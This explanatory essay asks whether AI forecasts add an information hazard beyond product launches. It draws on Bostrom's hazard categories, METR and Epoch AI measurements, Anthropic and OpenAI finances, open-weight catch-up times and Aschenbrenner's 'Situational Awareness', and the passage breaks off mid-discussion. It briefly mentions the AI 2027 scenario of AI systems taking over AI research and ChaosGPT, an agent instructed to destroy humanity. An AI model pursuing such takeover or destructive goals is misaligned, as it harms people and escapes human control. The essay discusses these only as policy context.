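# Do AI forecasts give away anything that AI products have not already shown?

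## What launches, benchmarks and forecasts each reveal

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) reveal their progress each time they release a model, the trained system behind a product such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. Other people forecast where the technology is heading. Some measure past progress and extend the trend, while others give a date by which they expect AI to do a certain job, or describe a possible future month by month. Many of these writers think AI is developing too fast for safety work to keep up, but their forecasts could speed it up further by prompting a competitor to pursue a capability sooner. Researchers disagree about how seriously to take this worry, given how much the companies already show.

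METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates for 14 models that companies had already released. *METR Time Horizons*, an outside analysis of the figures, estimated that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, but still thought the pace suggested a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Engineers at a rival company could have tried the models before any of this was published, so the question is what they could learn from the forecast that they could not learn from the models.

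### Information hazards and demonstration hazards

The vocabulary for the dispute comes from the philosopher Bostrom (2011), whose *Information Hazards* defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when somebody spreads, or might spread, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He sorted these hazards partly by what passes from one person to another.

A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The closest thing in AI would be a detailed training recipe. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all a well-prepared developer needs to work out the rest. Drawing attention to particular ideas or data can create an attention hazard, even when they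 are already public. An adversary has countless ways to do harm, and anyone who singles out the potent ones shortens the search. Bostrom wrote that if defenders talk mostly about viral attacks, they may signal that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals. He added that suppression can backfire in the same way, since people who discover a secret tend to assume it is worth having.

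In his account of idea hazards, Bostrom also remarked that the "mere demonstration" that something such as a nuclear bomb is possible can make it likelier that someone else will succeed in building one. He did not name this effect, but it can be called demonstration hazard, the risk created when people see something done and so learn that it is possible. The comments below Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, a guide to Bostrom's paper, describe the mechanism. A demonstration reveals that something can be done, without any data on how. An imitator who knows this no longer fears spending years on a dead end, though how much that relief is worth depends on what the imitator believed beforehand.

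On a strict reading, a forecast cannot create a demonstration hazard, because nobody has yet done what it predicts. At most it can be an idea hazard or an attention hazard. Even that is uncertain, because Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, and nobody knows whether a forecast for 2027 is true when it is published.

Convergence Analysis points out that people judge information hazards in advance, on what they know at the time, so it seems fair to treat a forecast as hazardous in proportion to its chance of being right. The measurements behind a forecast may also be true already when it is published, as may the claim that informed people expect what it predicts. A wrong forecast could do damage too, by setting off a race towards something that is in fact far away. Bostrom left harm from false information out of his paper because he thought many of its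 forms obvious, but any assessment of whether forecasts speed up AI has to include it. A commenter on the guide raised the further difficulty of self-fulfilling prophecies, for which the line between true and false is unclear. For example, a prediction of rapid progress might attract the money that makes rapid progress possible.

### A ladder of publications

Publications about AI progress differ in how far they go beyond what people outside AI companies have already seen. The table is ordered from a product the public can already use to a story about the future.

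| Publication | What it claims | What backs it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | This is feasible now. No date for anything further, and at most hints of the route | A working product | Anyone with access to it |
| Benchmark score | A model performs this well now on a fixed set of tasks. No date, no route | Test results | Anyone who can get both the model and the tasks |
| Report on an unreleased model | Something beyond the public products already works. Sometimes part of the route | Internal data and interviews | The company, and whoever it lets in |
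| Trend analysis | Progress has run at a certain rate. Dates follow only if the line continues | Many past measurements | Anyone, where data and code are open |
| Dated forecast | A capability will probably exist by a certain time. The route is often left vague | Trends, mathematical models, judgement | Anyone can inspect the reasoning, but the date only once it has passed |
| Written scenario | A dated sequence of events, with a rough route and the conduct of companies and states | Forecasts joined up by a story | As for a forecast, one event at a time |

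A launch provides the firmest evidence of the three. Buyers can use the model, and competitors can reverse-engineer it, which Bostrom counts among the ways firms learn from their rivals' products. Even so, a product's abilities are not obvious on the day it comes out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, combines many benchmark scores into a single number, its Capabilities Index. In November 2026 it tried six models, including the index's top two, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office. *Our latest work* reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee. A rival who had read only the scores could easily have thought the products more useful than Epoch's staff found them.

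Scores can also understate what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound, and that they cannot reliably forecast what later models will do. Tests can also stop giving accurate results as models improve. According to One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, METR's measure rose from four-minute tasks in 2024 to 17-hour tasks in April 2026, when METR could no longer measure accurately with its existing methods. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research had become harder to measure.

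Reports on unreleased models fall somewhere between products and forecasts. The best example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Much of the evidence came from models that the public had never used and that METR could identify only by codename. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. That argument fails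 once the internal models are included, so the report showed outsiders something that no launch had.

But they had to take much of it on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but defended the decision. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". In Bostrom's terms, Anthropic withheld the data but disclosed the idea. Rivals may also have inferred from the redactions at least that such a roadmap existed.

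Trend analyses are much easier to check, at least up to the present. The page for METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the raw data and the analysis code, so anyone can redraw the chart. Anything beyond the last data point is doubtful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

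Forecasts with dates can change a lot in a short time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their expectations had hardly changed. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds of such a system before 2029. Within a week of METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected the system in 2027, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They interpreted METR's findings as showing that AI had already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of that pace had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. Their methods still produced medians or dates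 from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

A competitor who read both updates got two quite different answers from largely the same people and could not tell which was right, because forecasts can only be scored later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts covering 18 months of AI progress and found that most forecasters had expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies had expected slightly too much.

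A scenario is even harder to score as right or wrong, because it makes so many claims at once. *AI 2027*, which members of the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a dated story of AI systems that take over AI research. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues judged that the real acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Eleven days later Naam calculated that the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google saw in practice. They checked different parts of the scenario, so both could be correct. A vivid description can also stir up reactions that the same content in dry prose would not, an effect Bostrom called evocation hazard.

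### Feasibility, dates and rivals' intentions

A competitor's next move depends on whether it learns that a capability is feasible or when to expect it. A company that thinks a capability is possible but 20 years away has little reason to buy chips for it today, but it might buy them immediately if it came to expect the capability by 2027. Forecasters mainly estimate dates. Epoch AI, for example, describes its mission as clarifying "when and how" transformative AI will be developed.

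People can also learn that others are pursuing the capability without hearing any claim about what AI can do. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A rival can use that figure to judge how hard Anthropic is trying, though not to build a better model. A government that cares little about exact dates may still react to what another country's companies are building.

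The engineers in the January 2026 case already knew from using the models that the abilities on show were feasible, and they knew from the launches which companies were pursuing them. From the extended trend line, they could also get a date and a weaker indication of feasibility, since it suggested that nothing was likely to stop the trend on the way to much stronger systems.

### The hazard that a forecast adds

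Whether that suggestion matters depends on the counterfactual effect, the difference a publication makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival would match some capability in 24 months on its own, in 18 after seeing a launch, and in 17 after also reading a forecast. The rival has gained seven months, but the forecaster is responsible for only one of them, and for less than that if another analyst would have made the same forecast from the same open data a few weeks later.

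Under Bostrom's definition, as Convergence Analysis notes, information is hazardous if it carries a risk of some harm, whether or not the world would have been better off without it. So a forecast can be an information hazard even when there is no reason to withhold it. The dispute is about how much hazard a forecast adds, because that is all a forecaster controls. Companies will go on launching products whatever the forecaster decides. Publishing a forecast can also slow AI down. Lifland and colleagues used their November forecast to call for an industry-wide pause, which would have that effect if companies or governments acted on the call.

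Some people think products have already shown so much that forecasts have little left to reveal. Others think forecasts add a hazard of their own, because they direct attention to capabilities that no product yet has. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that such information probably speeds up development somewhat, but helps society prepare by considerably more. He has since come to expect very rapid progress and called for a pause, as Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. People who hold these three views disagree about how convincing a forecast can be beside a demonstration, whether released products show the most that AI can do, and what competitors and investors have done after launches and after forecasts.

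## The view that products leave forecasts little to reveal

If competitors already learn what they need from launches, forecasters can publish without speeding anything up. The argument has five steps:

1. AI companies have to launch products to earn revenue, so their progress becomes public whatever forecasters do.
2. A launch convinces people that something is feasible better than any prediction can.
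3. The people able to build frontier models, the most capable of their time, follow launches more closely than anyone else.
4. Forecasters work mostly from public data, which those same people can read for themselves.
5. So a forecast adds little to what a competitor already knows.

Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, gave one of the main reasons for this view in 2022, and Paul Christiano gave several more in 2023. Neither set out the argument in these steps. Christiano was defending the publication of test results on existing models, so applying his reasons to forecasts extends them a little.

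### The 2022 exchange about scaling

When Epoch AI announced its founding in 2022, it said it would gather data on the past two decades of machine learning and extrapolate from them. A reader asked how it would decide what to publish, accepting that such analyses could be extremely useful but worrying that they could also get people excited about scaling (training larger models with more computing power). *The Economist* had already featured Epoch's work under the headline "The blessings of scale", though the reader did not claim that the article had done harm.

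Sevilla replied that talk of scaling was unlikely to make major companies invest much more, because they already had huge incentives to invest. He thought people in AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss such things openly, though Epoch let any staff member object to a planned publication.

His point about incentives is easier to accept now than it was then. Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), drawing on a later filing, reports revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure also rose, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*.

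That is roughly a ninetyfold increase, so whatever incentives existed in 2022 had not yet pushed spending close to its limit. Anthropic was a young company then, and its growth is weak evidence about the large companies Sevilla probably had in mind. The figures are also not evidence that forecasts caused the increase. Still, it was reasonable in 2022 to worry that a persuasive chart might get somebody to spend more. By 2026, sales figures were a much stronger reason to spend than any chart.

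### How far companies have to launch

The accounts Anthropic published in October 2026, when it applied to list its shares, strongly support the first step. Its customers mostly pay by usage, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* points out that many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. A finished model that stays in the laboratory therefore earns nothing while the company keeps paying for chips. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure.

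Models also stop selling quickly as they age. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. OpenAI cut its prices to a fifth in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September.

OpenAI depends on new models in much the same way. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the recovery partly to demand for its more recent models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualised revenue then did not grow in October or November, and that the company's quarterly performance was running nearly 20% below its own projections. A company in that position will want to launch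 something soon, regardless of what anyone has forecast.

Still, AI companies do not strictly have to launch any particular model. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (2026). Its operating loss in the third quarter was only $567 million, so it could hold back a model for a long time without running out of money. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that it has already delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. OpenAI can less easily wait, because its operating loss was $10.9 billion in the same quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

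The first step therefore holds for the industry in general, but a given capability may not become public soon after a company achieves it, because companies can use a model internally before they sell it. The longer they do this, the longer a forecast may be the best public indication of what is coming.

### Why Christiano expected little acceleration

The second step holds for abilities that a product already has, since an engineer who doubts them can try the product. Christiano mainly supported the third step. He argued that people who work with language models every day have a much better feel for the models' strengths and weaknesses than outsiders do, so published evaluations mostly inform outsiders and are least useful to the people who do most to drive progress.

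He also thought that the people excited about scaling were already pushing as hard as they could. They were short of computing power, investment and trained scientists, so each additional enthusiast would speed things up by less than the one before.

Money no longer looks like the tightest of these limits, at least for Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141.1 billion by mid-2026 and still had most of it. Chips are harder to get. Anthropic warned investors that it competes for compute with some of the world's largest technology companies, many of which develop rival models, and that most advanced chipmaking capacity is in Taiwan. If a forecast persuaded someone to invest another billion dollars in Anthropic, some of the money would go to outbidding other AI companies for the same chips, so the industry as a whole would speed up by less than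 the investment suggests.

Christiano's next reason was that progress depends on many things, including hardware, research ideas, commercial demand and the time it takes to train engineers, so most of them cannot have a giant effect. He complained that the causes people worried would speed up progress, such as media attention, popular products and new recruits to the field, often seemed together to explain far more than 100% of the variation in its pace. Anyone who thinks forecasts matter a lot therefore has to explain which other causes matter less.

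He was also sceptical that useful ideas depend on somebody drawing attention to them. His example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. He wrote that several people had come up with it independently within two months of the 2020 release of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They had access to the model and did not need a forecast to get the idea.

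Finally, he expected a later slowdown to offset part of any acceleration, because extra investment today uses up easy improvements that developers would otherwise have made later. For AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal, he guessed that each day of progress gained now would mean half a day lost later, though he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 of a day.

This argument is weaker for hardware, for a reason Christiano gave in a footnote. If every part of AI development moved forward by a day, AI would arrive exactly one day earlier, with no later slowdown to offset the gain. So if later slowdowns partly offset some kinds of progress, other kinds must bring AI forward by more than their share. He put improvements in the quantity and quality of compute in that second group. On this account, a forecast that led someone to write better software for agents might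 do little lasting harm, but one that led someone to build a chip factory a year early could do considerably more. By 2026, a very large part of the industry's money was going into chips and data centres.

Two of Christiano's reasons are also in tension. He thought that capability information accelerated AI mostly by increasing interest and investment, and rather little by improving research. If so, it is not very reassuring that engineers have nothing to learn, because the people who decide on investments are mostly not engineers. They are the outsiders who, by his own account, learn the most from published information. The third step of the argument leaves them out because it covers only people who can build frontier models.

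Investors seem to pay close attention to ordinary financial results. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) cites a Reuters report that some current and prospective investors had cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances. This is only one episode, and it happened during a wider fall in technology shares, but it fits the view that by 2026 investors had better evidence than forecasts.

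### How much comes from public data

Epoch AI's work illustrates the fourth step. Its early study of computing trends covered more than 100 models, and it released the data so that others could check and extend the work. Much of what it published in November 2026 was similar. For example, it estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, and that the computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped had doubled in a quarter. A frontier developer that wanted such numbers could pay an analyst to produce them, and may well have done so already.

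Smaller companies and government ministries are less likely to have put the scattered public figures together themselves, so they can learn something new from a chart that does. The fourth step of the argument is therefore strongest for readers who are already at the forefront of AI.

Some forecasts rest on evidence from inside AI companies. The AI Futures Project moved its dates forward in November 2026 largely because of what METR had found inside Anthropic. But METR had already published those findings, so competitors could read them directly. The forecast added an interpretation of what they meant for the date of automated research. If the episode sped anything up, METR's disclosure was much more responsible than the forecast.

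### What people would try anyway

A commenter on Christiano's post thought the first question was whether people would have done something anyway, since very different considerations apply if they would not have. The example was ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody had instructed to destroy humanity. If people are going to build such agents soon anyway, the commenter thought it plainly better for evaluators to try a careful version in a controlled setting first. But the commenter thought it probably a bad idea to build a better version than anyone would otherwise have tried, or to build one much sooner. The commenter conceded that nobody knows in advance exactly which things people would have done anyway.

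For forecasts, the test is whether a competitor would have pursued the predicted capability at about the same time without reading the forecast. In 2026, competitors would almost certainly pursue general goals such as better coding agents anyway, because they can see how much their rivals earn from them. It is less obvious that they would independently pursue a capability that nobody sells yet.

The same commenter raised the possibility that each laboratory might build something only because it expects the others to, but did not think this mattered for ChaosGPT, which someone was going to build regardless. It may matter more for frontier models. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, and as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. A company with that outlook acts partly on what it expects its rivals to achieve. If forecasts have helped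 form those expectations, then what companies would do "anyway" already includes some of the effect of earlier forecasts, and the redundancy argument will understate that effect.

### What the open-weight delay implies

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, give one measure of how quickly others catch up after a launch. In May 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier put the delay at three months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used a different index and calculated that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released 3.4 months before it, though the best closed model was still well ahead.

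Four months may underestimate the delay, however. *how far behind are open models* compared results on public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The delay also varies by task and by model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists delays of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In Epoch's May data, GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a score of 150.0, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 passed it with 151.6 the following April, more than eight months later, though the margins of error overlap. Earlier delays were longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4.

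Suppose a follower takes four to eight months to match a closed model after its launch. Once the model launches, the follower can simply use it, so a forecast of the same capability adds nothing. A forecast can help the follower only if it arrives before the launch and the follower believes it strongly enough to commit staff and chips. Even then, the most the follower can gain without overtaking the leader is those four to eight months, which would give both companies the capability on the same day. A forecast could do more damage only by helping a follower overtake the leader or by making the leader go faster.

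This limit is probably the best quantitative support for the redundancy argument. But the same figures also suggest that companies do not always wait for proof. Four months is a short time to plan, train and test a large model, so the developers of open-weight models had probably begun work before the launches they went on to match. Earlier launches may have convinced them, or they may have been using similar methods and reached similar results. Forecasts may also have led them to expect the capability. Some may have relied on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, so that the launch gave them training data as well as proof. We cannot tell from the length of the delay which of these mattered most.

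### The next model

The biggest problem with the argument that forecasts are redundant is that a product launch shows only what the current model can do. A company deciding whether to pay for the next model needs to know whether it will be much better, which is what forecasts are about.

Defenders of the argument can reply that nobody sees a launch in isolation. OpenAI's models had the following scores in Epoch's May data:

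| Model | Release | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.2 |

That is an increase of about one point a month. Anyone who had followed these launches could have guessed without a forecast that OpenAI's next model would score somewhat higher.

The reply works well for the next model or two. A frontier developer has its own test results and a good idea of what its latest training methods can do, so an outsider's extrapolation is unlikely to change its plans for the coming months. The reply works less well for people without those advantages. To draw a trend line, they need an index such as Epoch's, which trend analysts supply. The index is also imprecise. Epoch's range for GPT-5, 146.4 to 157.6, is wide enough to include the central estimates for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

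Someone who extends this line of scores to 170 points still does not know whether a model with that score could replace a team of researchers, or whether progress will speed up once models do more of the research themselves. Forecasters try to answer those questions, and people who have seen the same product launches disagree about the answers.

Companies cannot put off such questions until the next launch. Anthropic has to book much of its computing capacity years in advance, before it knows how much its customers will use, and its $110 billion agreement with Amazon runs until 2036. It can judge fairly well from past launches what to expect in 2027. For the decade after that it has to rely on forecasts, though it may well prefer its own to those outsiders have published.

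## The view that forecasts add a hazard of their own

People who think forecasts add a hazard of their own worry mostly about readers who have money or authority but no laboratory, such as companies planning for the 2030s, investors and defence ministries. These readers cannot tell from today's products what they will need, and forecasters offer to tell them. The redundancy argument largely leaves these readers out. People who hold this view can accept that no forecast has ever proved anything feasible, because they think forecasts can speed up AI in other ways.

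### Four ways to speed things up

A forecast can draw attention to facts that are already public, creating what Bostrom called an attention hazard. He suggested that the "buzz" around an idea was one sign of how much could still be gained from it.

A good example is *Situational Awareness*, the essay Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, shortly after leaving OpenAI, where he had worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Aschenbrenner (2024) said he had relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. Apart from the gossip, outsiders could have found most of the facts themselves. He predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, in an effort he called The Project. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he wrote that the idea surprised most of his San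 Francisco friends because they had never considered it, but that most found it obvious once they did. If that is accurate, they already knew the relevant facts and only needed somebody to point out what those facts implied.

A forecast can also supply a date, which investors and states can use to decide when to commit. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a critical scorecard of the essay, the waiting time for large gas turbines has reached six years. A company that wants its own power station in 2032 therefore has to order the turbine in 2026, while one that expects to need it in 2040 can wait until 2034. Neither company can learn from a product launch which date to plan for. Timing matters to financial investors too. Aschenbrenner told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that an investor could make perhaps 100 times their money if markets priced in AGI tomorrow, and probably more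 by buying in the right order, starting with the chip designer Nvidia, then chip manufacturing, electricity and natural gas.

States have made huge commitments based on an expectation. In Aschenbrenner's account of the atomic bomb, Einstein's letter to the US president in 1939 led to a committee and $6,000 for the physicist Enrico Fermi. The British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, and the United States began a full-scale effort that December. Nobody had exploded a bomb by then, but experiments had convinced enough scientists that one was possible.

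Third, a forecast can name the bottleneck that is holding everybody up. Aschenbrenner argued that electricity, more than chips, would limit the growth of American AI, and that natural gas could get around the problem. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* puts this argument about six months ahead of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's headline figures, so an early reader had some time to secure sites and gas contracts before everyone else wanted them. Anthropic had a similar worry in 2026 when it redacted METR's evidence about what was speeding up Anthropic's research, though that evidence concerned its own methods and was not a forecast.

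Finally, a forecast can lead rivals to expect one another to race. Suppose two countries, A and B, each have to decide whether to race for some capability, and that the outcomes are worth the following to A:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10 | 0 |
| A races | 8 | 4 |

The numbers are made up, but they represent a country that would prefer mutual restraint and fears being left behind. If *p* is the probability that B races, holding back is worth 10(1 − *p*) to A, and racing is worth 8(1 − *p*) + 4*p*. Holding back is better for A if *p* is below one third. A forecast that raises A's estimate of *p* from 25% to 40% therefore makes racing the better choice for A, even if A learns nothing new about what AI can do. If B has the same preferences and knows that A has read the forecast, B also has more reason to race.

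The effect disappears if racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Sevilla seems to have thought that large companies were in roughly that position in 2022, when he said they already had huge incentives to invest. It is less clear that governments were in the same position.

Bostrom described a related problem for a country far ahead in military technology. Because its discoveries leak, moving faster may only give both sides more destructive weapons sooner. To prolong its advantage, the country might advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. A forecast that a rival is about to catch up makes going slowly look reckless. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes a similar complaint about Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay. It uses securitisation theory, which holds that issues become security threats partly because influential people present them that way. It compares his emphasis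 on national security with the narratives that have done most to stop great powers dealing with existential threats, and argues that he gave too little thought to a pause.

### What this does to the original question

Only the first mechanism is an attention hazard. The other three concern timing, the route and rivalry. Even if forecasts reveal nothing about feasibility that products have not already shown, they could still do harm by speeding up AI through any of the four. A product launch does not show when the next capability will arrive, at most hints at the obstacles, and reveals little about what a foreign government is planning. A forecast can add information on all three. It can also speed up AI merely by drawing attention to it, even if it contains no new information.

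Anyone arguing that forecasts are harmless therefore has to show not only that launches are more convincing, but also that investors and officials would have reached the same expectations at about the same time anyway, or would not have acted on them.

The view is also harder to test, because if a forecast can speed up AI without telling anyone anything new, almost any investment that follows could be attributed to it.

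### Claybrough's criticism of Epoch AI

In a short public post, Jonathan Claybrough argued that Epoch AI was accelerating AI by informing investors and policymakers that AI was of huge economic importance, identifying the bottlenecks they should work around, and building benchmarks for developers to optimise for. He assumed, as was common among the people he was addressing, that nobody yet knows how to make AGI safe, so anything that brings it closer makes a catastrophe more likely.

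He also complained that Epoch did not seem to be doing anything to reduce the danger. Its staff had recently spent much of a podcast discussing how AI might replace human workers within five to ten years, and he heard not even a hint of the risks. He suggested some charitable explanations, though, for example that Epoch expected governments to handle AI better if they understood its importance early.

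Sevilla replied in a personal capacity and said other managers might not endorse his views. He took the risks of AI seriously and had co-founded Epoch partly to gather evidence on them, but he had become more sceptical over the previous two years. He attributed this to society's reaction to AI, his experience in several risk evaluations, and the pace of AI development, which had been more gradual than he had expected ten years earlier. He now worried less about a violent AI takeover than about the concentration of AI development and how ordinary humans would keep their wealth in the very long term.

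He also wanted AI to arrive soon enough to benefit his parents, his friends and himself, and would accept a limited amount of extra risk for that. On balance he favoured slightly faster development, but was nervous about it because he considered his beliefs brittle.

He said Epoch's managers had chosen not to discuss AI risk publicly because they disagreed among themselves, thought it would alienate people sceptical of the risk, and did not think the evidence was good enough to write about. Some people had told him they hoped Epoch would gain influence first and speak about risk later, but he was uncomfortable with that strategy. He thought Epoch's main funder, Open Philanthropy, mostly wanted evidence for its own models of AI, and said that Epoch kept full editorial control. Epoch aimed to supply reliable evidence so that other people would argue and decide better. To do that, it was willing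 to publish some work that could "plausibly speed up AI development", such as the FrontierMath benchmark and a paper on distributed training.

Sevilla concedes much of Claybrough's complaint about benchmarks here, but not that Epoch's trend analyses or forecasts had brought in more investment, which he had thought unlikely in 2022. Because he now favours slightly faster development, he might publish forecasts even if he thought they sped it up a bit. Epoch's continued publishing is therefore weak evidence that forecasts are harmless.

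### Benchmarks and technical papers

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns its 300 core problems. OpenAI also has the solutions, except those for a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. For that set, OpenAI would get only the questions. Under the agreement, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know the details. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with them.

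A developer with hard problems and checked answers can compare training methods and keep whichever works best. This is useful when older tests have become too easy to distinguish between good methods. One commenter on the episode doubted that the benefit was large, since OpenAI could have hired mathematicians itself and lost only a little time. That seems right for a company of its size, but Epoch had gone looking for funders, so OpenAI might not have commissioned such a set as early on its own. OpenAI later paid for even harder problems, presumably because it found the first ones useful.

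Either way, the help came from the problems and answers themselves, which OpenAI could use without believing anything about the future. Distributed training splits a model's training across many machines, sometimes at different sites, so a paper on it could help a developer that cannot get enough power in one place. Such a paper comes closer to naming a bottleneck, but it still gives technical help that most forecasts do not. Sevilla's concession is therefore good evidence that Epoch may have sped up AI, but rather weak evidence that forecasts do.

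### Mechanize

After Claybrough's post, three Epoch employees left to start a company, and a commenter called the post extremely prescient. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said they would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy" as soon as possible. They put the market at about $60 trillion a year, the total pay of the world's workers. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025) reports that they started with software engineering.

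The announcement reads much like an analyst's list of bottlenecks turned into a business plan. The founders wrote that current models were unreliable, could not carry out long plans, and struggled with long contexts, images and acting on their own. They proposed to sell training environments to fix these problems. Less than four weeks earlier, all three had co-authored GATE, a model of how AI automation might affect the economy. Epoch AI's page *Jaime Sevilla* lists GATE among its director's publications.

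People who study what is holding AI back may go on to remove those obstacles, and an organisation that trains forecasters may end up training developers. But Mechanize is better evidence about the effects of employing forecasters than about the effects of publishing forecasts. Its founders had helped write Epoch's reports, so they did not need to read them to learn what they knew. If Epoch had kept its forecasts private, they could still have started the same company, and everyone else would have known less.

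It is also unclear how much the company could speed up AI. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported the hostile reaction to the launch. In the argument that followed, one sceptic pointed out that start-ups often announce wildly ambitious goals and typically fail, and that many others, including Tesla and Alphabet, were already trying to automate work.

The investors included Patel and Sholto Douglas, whom Aschenbrenner had thanked in 2024 for discussions that shaped his essay. They were familiar with the argument before most of the public had heard it, so forecasts do not seem to have newly persuaded the investors.

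### What "Situational Awareness" asked for

Aschenbrenner's essay is the best test of this view, because it was a forecast and partly a call for national action. He extended trends in computing power and algorithms and found AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He thought AI systems might then automate AI research and do ten years of algorithmic work in a year or less.

His main claim about The Project was that the government would step in by 2027 or 2028, whether anyone liked it or not. He described this claim as "not normative, but descriptive". Yet he also in effect recommended starting soon, since he called The Project the only sane option and said that earlier seemed better because officials would need a couple of years to secure the laboratories and organise the work.

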